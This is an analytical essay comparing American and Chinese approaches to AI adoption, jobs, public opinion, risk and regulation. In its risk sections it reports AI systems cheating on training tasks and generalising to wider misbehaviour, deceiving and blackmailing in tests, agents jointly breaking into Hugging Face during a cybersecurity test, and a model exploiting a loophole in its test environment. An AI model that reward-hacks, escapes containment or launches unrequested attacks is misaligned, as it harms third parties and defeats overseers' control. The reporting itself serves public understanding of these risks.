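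Most of the disagreement comes from who is counted. Most American businesses are small, and each counts as much as Walmart in the Census Bureau's main figure. When the bureau's researchers weighted firms by number of employees in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the adoption rate rose from 18% to 32%. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of them at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Ramp's customers already use a modern way to pay their bills, so they are probably quicker than most firms to buy software.

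In November 2025, the Census Bureau also broadened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), this raised measured adoption from about 10% to about 18%. In October 2026, the bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" to comply with Trump's executive order, as Willison reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The effect on responses may be small because the new question explains the old name, but a business that uses a chatbot to write advertisements might hesitate to say it uses super intelligence.

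Despite these problems, adoption has clearly grown. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp) reports that 13% of the 23,717 employees Gallup surveyed in February used AI daily. By August, the share in Gallup's survey was 16%. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from about 30% in February to about 40% in October under the same Census question.

### Faster workers, few extra profits

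In the survey that Nordqvist reports, workers spent 6.3% of all working hours using generative AI in May 2026 and saved time equal to 2.2% of all working hours. Each hour spent with AI therefore saved about 20 minutes. Averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI, the saving was just under an hour in a 40-hour week. If all that time went into extra work, output per hour would rise by about 2%, roughly as much as it rises in the United States in one good year.

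These are workers' own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In 2025 the research group METR timed experienced programmers and found that AI had slowed them by 19%, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools are far better now, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

The gains are much harder to find in company accounts. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80% of respondents who use AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 37% attributed any operating profit to it, about the same share as in 2025. Part of the reason may be that some workers finish earlier, or write longer reports that colleagues then have to read. Running costs also lead one in five organisations to limit their use of AI. The price of each unit of text has fallen, but companies use so much more of it that their bills have grown. Altman promised intelligence "too cheap to meter", and McKinsey's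 Michael Chui observes that AI isn't that cheap for demanding work. This is an early problem for the abundance narrative, though heavy demand is also a sign that buyers find AI worth paying for.

Flat profits don't prove that AI has failed, however. If companies compete as Andreessen expects, they pass their savings on to customers through lower prices. But their productivity should still rise. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

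The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, with output up 0.8% and employment down 0.7%. About half of the gain would come from employing fewer people. That is under 0.5% a year, far below the 20% annual growth in Amodei's "dream scenario" for developing countries. The executives may well be too cautious, since they answered before the latest models came out and used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

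So far AI has affected American output mainly through construction and equipment. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, equal to 2.1% of GDP. CSIS calculates that without information-processing equipment and software, the economy would have grown by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. This figure overstates the country's dependence on AI, because America imports many of the chips and servers, and imports don't add to GDP. A new data centre also makes households better off only if people later find good uses for it.

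Workers who already have good jobs seem to be benefiting more from AI. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, found that Americans who use AI at work report working faster and more creatively, but are also more likely to have had a high-quality job to begin with.

### The missing white-collar jobs

American companies have announced few layoffs that they blame on AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026. By comparison, data centres have added an estimated 319,000 construction jobs above the normal trend since 2022. These announced cuts reached a record 38,579 in May 2026, then fell to 1,265 in October. When the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had changed their total employment, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change.

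None of this counts people whom companies never hired. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an attempt to estimate this shortfall by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and its partner RAISE US. The researchers found that white-collar employment is 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. It has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall from the trend to slow hiring and name AI as a possible cause.

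The timing makes it unlikely that AI caused most of this. In September 2023, months after white-collar employment began to fall, only 3.7% of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The job openings rate peaked at 7.5% in March 2022 (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*), eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Interest rates rose sharply that year, and many technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. A trend based on the 2010s, when borrowing was cheap, may also not be a good guide to the 2020s.

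In June, Goldman Sachs estimated from its own modelling that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries most affected. Even if losses had continued at that rate every month since ChatGPT's release, they would total about 530,000 jobs, roughly a third of the gap. The true total is probably lower, because few companies used AI in the early months.

Stronger evidence of damage comes from data on young workers. Graylin cites Stanford economists who attribute a fall in early-career jobs in software development and customer service to AI. They used payroll records to compare young workers with older ones in similar jobs, and controlled for changes at each employer. This separates the effect of AI from that of interest rates much better than a national trend does, because expensive borrowing should affect a company's whole staff. But companies that are short of money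 often cut entry-level hiring first, so the method can't rule out every other explanation.

Recent employment figures are mixed. In October 2026 the job openings rate was 4.6%, its highest since May 2024, and the increase was led by finance and professional services, two fields thought to be highly exposed to AI. But the hiring rate hardly moved, and total employment fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000.

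Employers have a poor record of predicting how AI will affect the size of their workforce. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to reduce it within a year, but a year later only 14% reported that it had. Now 39% expect a reduction.

### Young workers and automation in China

Chinese unemployment among people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, reached 18.9% in August 2025, as that summer's graduates looked for work. AI probably explains little of this. Under an older method that included students, the rate had already reached 21.3% in June 2023, before most Chinese companies had a useful language model. A collapsing property market, weak consumer spending and about 12 million new graduates a year are more obvious causes. In its summary of Chen and Rithmire's work, the Harvard Business School AI Institute says that AI may worsen youth unemployment, and that companies have so far deployed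 it mainly in Beijing and Shanghai.

The evidence on industrial robots covers a longer period and is more worrying. In a 2022 working paper, the economists Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang compared Chinese workers in places with more and less exposure to robots. Greater exposure reduced employment and hourly pay, and those who kept their jobs worked longer hours. China's manufacturing grew enormously over the same years, so the country could gain while many of the workers most exposed to robots became worse off. AI Plus could repeat this pattern if officials meet their adoption targets without protecting jobs.

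Protection is weakest for people without an ordinary employer. Xu describes how taxi drivers in Wuhan protested in 2024 against driverless cars run by the technology company Baidu. The drivers wrote in a letter that street-hailed taxis were "on the brink of extinction". The letter spread across the country, but the cars stayed on the road and other cities introduced them too. Xu still expects the government to step in if large technology companies start laying off many workers.

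### Who expects to benefit?

Public opinion differs between the two countries much more than adoption does. Xu cites a Stanford study in which 84% of Chinese respondents said they were excited about AI, against 38% of Americans. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, also found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. The two results probably aren't independent, because Stanford's AI Index has regularly taken its international comparisons from Ipsos.

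Ipsos asks people whether products and services that use AI make them excited and, separately, whether they make them nervous, so a respondent can agree with both. The Pew Research Center asks Americans which feeling is stronger. In 2025, only 10% were more excited than concerned, 50% were more concerned than excited, and most of the rest felt both equally. The low American figure therefore depends partly on how the question is worded, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five differently worded surveys that the research site Our World in Data compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). Our World in Data also cited a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

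Young Americans use AI a lot but don't like it much. Xu cites a Gallup poll in which only 18% of Generation Z, people born from the late 1990s to the early 2010s, felt hopeful about AI. In an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters in March, only Iran and the Democratic Party had a worse net rating than AI.

Ipsos interviews people online, and in China, Indonesia and several other developing countries its respondents are more urban, better educated and richer than the population as a whole. This must explain some of the difference between these countries and the United States, where nearly everyone is online.

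Xu first points to recent history. Many successful middle-aged Chinese entrepreneurs grew up eating meat once a year, and their incomes rose as new technology arrived. China's GDP per person, at about $14,000, is still less than a sixth of America's, so people have more to gain from further growth. But rapid growth can't be the whole explanation, because Latin Americans are also fairly excited and their economies have grown slowly for more than a decade. Attitudes also vary within Asia. In earlier Ipsos polls, the Japanese were less excited than average and also among the least nervous.

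Trust in government could also matter. In Ipsos polls, Americans have been among the least likely to trust their own government to regulate AI, and many blame a few very rich executives for what the technology may do. Chinese leaders have already curbed the power of their technology billionaires once, in the crackdown that began in 2020. A Chinese worker may reasonably believe that the Party would restrain Alibaba if the company threatened social order, even if the Party did so to ensure its own survival.

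Fear of falling behind could make people enthusiastic without making them confident. Chinese schoolchildren learn from the Opium Wars that backward countries get beaten, and Xu found adults worried about becoming obsolete if they didn't master AI quickly. Someone with that worry might well tell a pollster that AI is exciting while studying it out of anxiety. Xu calls the Chinese "reluctant but pragmatic techno-optimists", a description that fits the high rate of use better than the 84% figure does.

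Some Chinese respondents may also avoid criticising a technology that the government promotes. Political scientists have measured this kind of reluctance with list experiments. One group sees several harmless statements, and a second group sees the same list plus a statement supporting the government. People say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal their answer to any one of them. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the extra statement. In 2019 Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found that direct questions overstated support for the Chinese government by around 25 percentage points. AI is a much less dangerous subject than the Party, and even a correction that large would leave excitement at 59%, well above the American figure. Self-censorship is also a poor explanation for enthusiasm in Brazil or Mexico.

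Americans may also have more to lose. Graylin cites World Bank estimates that AI could affect the work of over 60% of the American workforce and about 40% of China's, because more Americans work in offices. Xu thinks China is about a year behind in both the technology and the hype. If so, Chinese opinion could turn quickly once AI starts to replace programmers and accountants there. Recent growth and fear of falling behind seem to explain Chinese opinion better than self-censorship does, but no survey has yet properly separated their effects.

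### Why these figures can't rank the two models

Comparing national averages does not test the two approaches, because China and the United States each mix them. China's best-known laboratories are private, and the American government now owns shares in chipmakers and negotiates with AI companies over access to their models. The two countries' industries also contribute to each other's results. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, so a Chinese model helps raise American adoption. CSIS counts 286 Chinese companies on American stock exchanges. The Emirates lead Microsoft's ranking partly because their residents use ChatGPT.

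The figures are still good enough to refute some strong claims. The number of AI users in China more than doubled in a year, so state direction has not prevented rapid adoption there. Americans have adopted AI at a similar rate without national targets. But adoption is weak evidence of prosperity, and no government has yet shown that AI has raised a typical household's income.

Comparisons within a country would be more informative. Researchers could compare wages, employment and clinic waiting times in Chongqing, which is trying to meet its adoption target early, with those in similar cities that moved more slowly. The city would first have to define what the target measures. Researchers could also compare American states if some adopt wage insurance or retraining tax credits and their neighbours don't. The State Council set the AI Plus adoption targets only in August 2025, and Congress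 hasn't passed any of the proposed AI funds, so the policies that distinguish the two visions have had little time to affect anyone's income.

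## Which dangers does each vision take seriously?

Most of the harms and income expected from AI are still forecasts. Officials and executives write about four main kinds of harm. Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Mass-casualty misuse means someone uses AI to kill on a large scale, for example by making a virus. Concentration of power means AI lets one government or company dominate everyone else. Social harm means damage to jobs, public order, rights or trust. The first three could become existential risks, which threaten human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

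American laboratory leaders partly deserve their reputation for fearing extinction, and Chinese officials partly deserve theirs for fearing disorder. But Chinese technical bodies have warned about losing control of AI since 2024, and in September 2026 the American president dismissed such warnings as firmly as the Chinese government did.

### Amodei's account of the risks

The fullest account of these dangers by a company leader is *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). Amodei asked readers to picture the "powerful AI" of his 2024 essay as a country of 50 million geniuses that appeared around 2027. A national security adviser would want to know whether the country was hostile, whether terrorists could hire its people, who controlled it, and what it would do to the economy even if it stayed peaceful. These questions correspond to four of his five classes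 of risk. The fifth covers side effects of very rapid progress, such as reckless changes to human biology.

On loss of control, Amodei argues that developers can't fully predict what training will produce, that some models will misbehave in a persistent and focused way, and that a very capable model of that kind could be catastrophic. He rejects the view that models will only ever do what their developers train them to do, pointing out that models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests. But he doesn't go as far as those who argue that training will inevitably make models seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He thinks they mistake an abstract argument for proof, since real models pick up a mixture of humanlike motives from the text they learn from.

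One of Anthropic's experiments shows what he means. Researchers trained a version of the company's model, Claude, on real training tasks that it could pass by cheating, and told it not to cheat. The model cheated anyway, then began to misbehave in unrelated ways, as if it had learned that it was a bad character. When the researchers told it that cheating was allowed, the wider misbehaviour stopped. Few people would have guessed either result, so the experiment supports the claim that training is unpredictable, though it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

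Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the danger doesn't depend on a model's personality, because money, computers and influence help with most goals. He concludes that any system good enough at finding effective plans will find plans to acquire them. A defender of Amodei's view could reply that an agent may know a plan would work without being inclined to follow it, just as most able people never try to seize power. The disagreement is about whether developers can keep that inclination out of systems far more capable than today's.

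Amodei warns that AI could help amateurs carry out mass-casualty attacks. People who can make a biological weapon usually have years of training and a career to lose, he argues, while those who most want to kill strangers rarely have the skill. A model that guided them through every step would give them that ability. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. The company added filters that detect and block dangerous answers. For some models, these filters account for close to 5% of running costs.

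Amodei himself raises the best objection, that few violent people would have the patience for a project that takes months and could infect them. He replies that it only has to happen once. But the filter he proposes protects a model only while it runs on a server the developer controls, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one. American companies therefore can't prevent this kind of misuse alone, especially when Chinese open models are so popular.

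Amodei worries even more about governments and large organisations. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police willing to obey, and AI-controlled drones and surveillance could remove that limit. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the actor he fears most, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. The third group would include the Gulf monarchies, which could in principle seize the computers that American companies run there. To his credit, he includes his own industry, though he ranks it last.

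Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Employment figures so far show nothing on that scale. He also fears that people of lower intellectual ability could become a permanent underclass, because retraining would not help them much. And he expects some people to become rich enough to control government policy. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2% of American GDP, and Elon Musk's had already passed that share when Amodei was writing.

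### The call to slow down

In January, Amodei called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop or even substantially slow AI. He argued that other companies would build the same systems nearly as fast, and that authoritarian countries would continue even if every democracy stopped. Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for a slowdown. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were increasingly helping to build their successors. His second was that in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face.

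METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident shows that agents can cooperate on an attack nobody requested, but Amodei's timeline for something much worse is a guess about how quickly their abilities will grow.

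By "pacing", Amodei means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, while outside evaluators check the work. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
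3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He saw little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because models were then too primitive for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of the laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help develop the means to slow AI if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Then, days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

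The essay appeared on Saturday 12 September, and *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported the two rivals' support the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Musk had helped to stop the 90-day review of new models in May, so he had either changed his mind or seen that agreeing would require little of him. Putting the idea into practice is harder, as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) noted, and a promise to slow down doesn't commit anyone to anything until someone decides by how much.

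### Abundance and extinction in the same essay

Amodei's September essay opens with the hope of curing most major diseases in 5 to 10 years and turns to loss of control in its second paragraph. Altman has also made both kinds of claim. In 2023, he and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A year later, Altman predicted "massive prosperity".

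The promise and the warning are consistent because both follow from the forecast that AI will become much more capable. A system that could design a cure could probably also design a virus, and one that could run a research programme alone would be hard to supervise. People who expect AI to improve only modestly have little reason to believe either the promise or the warning.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why someone who fears AI would build it. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, so a careful company can make the whole industry safer by publishing its methods and putting pressure on competitors to match them. He calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies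 almost always become more interested in the practice.

The argument works only if others would build powerful AI anyway, and if the careful company removes more danger than it adds by competing. If a careless leader would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe and a careful one 6%, the careful company makes the world safer by joining, unless the extra competition rushes everyone so much that the risk under its own lead rises above 10%. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but nobody can observe how the field would have developed without the company.

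Critics have a less flattering explanation. Quartz read the January essay as a positioning statement by a billionaire asking society to restrain a technology his own company is racing to build. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called it as much a marketing message as a call to action, because the measures that make Claude safer also make it more reliable, which business customers value. Kahn did not accuse Amodei of insincerity.

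Others object to the proposals. Rules that a rich company can easily afford may ruin a start-up, and when the rich company helps to write them, economists call the problem regulatory capture. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

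Amodei acknowledges the accusations of hype and regulatory capture. He replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead, for its mission. It has also supported state safety laws that exempt smaller companies unlikely to build frontier models. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) presented honesty about both risks and benefits as part of the company's founding principle. Much of the public is unconvinced. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying people worry that companies or governments are "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

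A person can both believe a warning and profit from it, so it is more useful to ask which proposals would burden Anthropic. The filters cost money, and outside evaluators could embarrass the company. A slowdown that kept every laboratory in its current position would burden the leader much less, and Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. That is a good reason to let someone else set the pace, as Karpf suggests, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real. The break-in at Hugging Face involved a competitor's agents, and an outside evaluator investigated it.

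### Loss of control in Chinese documents

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so "AI safety" in an official text can mean keeping a model under its developers' control, protecting it from hackers or stopping it from criticising the Party.

China's main official list of AI dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, guidance from a standards committee that works under the country's internet regulator. The first version, published in September 2024, warns that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from people. It also warns that AI could help people without specialist training make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The second version, published a year later, adds the possibility of a sudden, unexpected leap in AI's intelligence and makes preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles.

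The third version, released in September 2026, warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for vigilance over whether this could exceed human control, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). In two years, the drafters had moved from describing a distant possibility to describing a trend they believed had already begun. Thorbecke notes that the committee also published the document in English, clearly for Western readers, so its purpose may be partly diplomatic.

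Other evidence comes from documents meant for Chinese officials. In 2025 China's revised national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Chinese emergency planning covers prevention and early warning as well as response, so the listing gives officials a reason to prepare. It doesn't show that they expect mass deaths from AI, because the plan also covers many smaller emergencies. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor AI, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. Thorbecke reports that Xi has since told Trump that AI "must be kept under human control".

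These texts fit the summary in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. On this view, AI is a danger that a well-organised state should be able to handle, like an epidemic. But the concern in these texts had not yet changed how companies behaved by the end of 2025, when none of China's leading developers had published a policy on how it would test for catastrophic dangers and respond to them.

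### Political stability first

The standards for AI services that Chinese regulators issued in March 2025 put a different danger first, violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity and social stability. These violations head a list of 31 risks that developers must guard against, according to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language and media. Companies must test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update it every month.

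A set of sample questions connected to the standards treats the promotion of human rights as a possible threat to state power. When the researchers asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two recommended none and praised the government's work instead. The third recommended some but added similar praise. One question to three models is a small test, but the standards clearly give priority to protecting state power.

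China Media Project uses this to dispute the view that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had found "a surprising consensus" in a safety-testing pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. China Media Project replied that ten of those companies had also contributed to the standards and would have understood "safety" in the Party's sense.

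This reply is right about the order of priorities but doesn't show that the other concerns are insincere. A government can fear losing control of both AI and its people. The two fears have had different practical effects, though, because companies must pass the political tests before they can launch a public service, while the framework's warnings about runaway AI are only guidance.

The Chinese and American accounts differ most sharply on which dangers they take seriously. Beijing treats control over what models tell people as part of safety, while Amodei counts it among the gravest dangers because an AI system that shapes everyone's opinions could keep a dictatorship in power indefinitely.

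The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, ranked the dangers similarly in an essay published on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's call. According to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), another Thorbecke column in The Straits Times, Chen's main concern was that deepfakes, foreign influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could ruin social stability. Cyberthreats came second, and he did not mention human extinction. Chen runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, so he would be expected to put foreign influence and hacking first, and a science minister might have ranked the dangers differently.

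### "Fearmongering" and an intelligence explosion

China dismissed that week's American warnings as "fearmongering". According to Thorbecke, Beijing saw the calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back.

Amodei's essays give Beijing grounds for that suspicion. In January he called blocking sales of chips and chipmaking tools to China perhaps the most important action to take, and in September he promised that pacing would preserve America's lead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan was for both countries to slow down while the United States stayed ahead. The risks could still be real, but Amodei is poorly placed to persuade Beijing of them.

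Some people in China's AI industry think it hasn't reached the dangerous stage yet. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. There is already evidence against this view. Thorbecke cites a security company's finding that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its closed environment during a cybersecurity test. She also cites a warning, in a paper co-written by DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

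In November the Party journal *Qiushi* published a much stronger warning. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* described signs that frontier models were already escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Beijing had dismissed a similar argument two months earlier. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called the essay's language the strongest on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

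*Qiushi* belongs to the Party's Central Committee and regularly prints Xi's speeches, so its editors would hardly publish such a claim if the leadership considered it unacceptable. But while Xi uses his speeches to instruct officials, an essay by someone else may only show which opinions Party members can now express. Unlike a State Council order, the *Qiushi* essay gave no ministry a task or a budget. Its main effect may be to protect Chinese scientists who want to discuss extinction, by making it harder to accuse them of repeating American propaganda. Similar language in an instruction to officials from Xi or the State Council would be much better evidence of a change in policy.

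### Trump, the Gulf and India

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 addresses several dangers, although it is better known for deregulation. It directs officials to test whether frontier models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also requires institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Amodei also supports mandatory screening, and cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus.

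America's AI Action Plan acknowledges that developers poorly understand how advanced models work, and it calls for research on controlling them. But it treats this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other fields where lives are at stake, and never discusses a model escaping human control. Like the Chinese standards, the plan also addresses political content, telling federal agencies to buy only models free of "ideological bias". An American company that ignores this loses the government as a customer, whereas a Chinese company that fails the political tests can't launch its service.

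In the autumn, as the AI laboratories called for a slowdown, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, according to The Times of Israel. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. He and the Chinese government rejected the same warnings within days of each other, partly because each suspected that a slowdown would help the other side.

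By early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). He had stopped denying the danger, but his view of what the government should do about it had changed much less.

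The Emirati and Saudi strategies treat risk mostly as a matter of ethics, privacy and cybersecurity, which a country has to manage if it wants investors and the public to trust it. Neither discusses loss of control. India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control as a risk, along with malicious use, discrimination and threats to national security. The guidelines focus more on deepfakes that target women and on harm to children, and one of their principles is "innovation over restraint".

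| | Loss of control | Mass-casualty misuse | Concentration of power | Social harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's January essay | A main theme | Bioweapons above all | Governments, then AI companies | Jobs, extreme wealth |
| China's safety frameworks | In all three versions | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Not the state's own power | Disorder, false information, discrimination |
| AI Plus | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed | Jobs, unreliable or biased models |
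| AI Action Plan | Research on controlling models | Weapons and cyberattacks | Chinese influence | Deepfakes, retraining |
| Emirati and Saudi strategies | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed | Ethics, privacy, skills |
| India's guidelines | Listed briefly | Under national security | Little | Deepfakes, bias, harm to children |

### Does silence mean lack of concern?

In August 2025, China's State Council issued AI Plus, which mentions unreliable and biased models but not loss of control. Less than a month later, the country's standards committee published its second safety framework, which warns of a sudden leap in intelligence. The leadership is unlikely to have changed its mind in that time. AI Plus is meant to get provincial officials to spread AI, whereas the framework is meant to inform developers of the risks, so someone who read only AI Plus would badly underestimate official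 concern.

The same caution applies to the Gulf. In November 2023 Saudi Arabia and the Emirates joined the United States, China and India in signing the Bletchley Declaration, a summit statement that warned of "catastrophic" harm and of problems in controlling advanced AI. Signing a declaration is easy, so it doesn't show that any of these governments was very worried. But their officials had at least considered the danger, even if a strategy for attracting investment wasn't a suitable place to discuss it.

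Omissions from a safety document are more revealing, because readers expect to find dangers there. The clearest omission concerns concentration of power. Chinese leaders do raise the issue between countries. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. But the Chinese frameworks don't treat the state's own use of AI as a danger, although the police already use it to watch the public. The risk sections of the AI Action Plan don't cover the government's own use either. Amodei does put democratic governments second on his list, and within weeks of his January essay, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Defense Department over the mass surveillance of Americans.

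## What kinds of regulation follow from each vision?

In China, a company needs official approval to offer a powerful new AI model to the public, and the outcome depends heavily on the model's output on political topics. An American company can legally release such a model without permission, although the White House interfered with two releases in the summer of 2026. In the Gulf, the people who would regulate the company may also own it.

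### Registration in China

China's main rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public applies to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and officials in Beijing make the final decision. The company has to explain where its training data came from, how it filters forbidden content and how the model performed in tests. The rules cover only public services, so a company can use an unregistered model in its own laboratory.

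A 2024 technical document set the pass marks. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the company's question bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The 5% limit stops companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

Once the service is running, the company has to label its output. Since September 2025, AI-generated material that people could mistake for the real thing has needed a visible notice and a hidden marker in the file. Social media platforms must check for the marker and warn their users. The CAC, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator share responsibility for these rules. Labels help against fraud as well as political rumours, so they have supporters far outside the Party.

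This system suits agents badly because officials designed it around what a model says. Test questions can show whether a model will criticise Xi Jinping, but they are little help in predicting whether an agent will empty someone's bank account. The newer measures on agents have been mostly guidance and warnings. In early 2026 the industry ministry warned of security risks in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and officials reportedly told state agencies and banks not to install it on office computers. The CAC has gone further with AI companions. In December 2025 it proposed requiring companies to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over when a user talks about suicide.

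Chinese officials enforce the existing rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, including some agents, in the first stage of a 2025 campaign. The industry ministry has added nearly 200 technical standards and is organising ethics reviews in several cities, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026).

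The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes the result as a government veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say. This is accurate for services offered to the public. A company can sue over a rejection or ask a higher authority to review it, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is also the office of a Party commission, and the Party leads the courts.

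### State laws and a secret federal review

Jernite and colleagues observe that the United States relies mainly on voluntary commitments and on lawsuits after something has gone wrong, whereas China writes more of its rules in advance. The most important exceptions in the United States are state laws. In his June essay, Amodei explained why Anthropic supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. Making companies disclose their tests would give lawmakers the evidence to write better rules later.

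California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, meaning incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days, and tell it about dangers from models they use only internally. The law protects whistleblowers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't let the state block a model's release, regardless of the test results.

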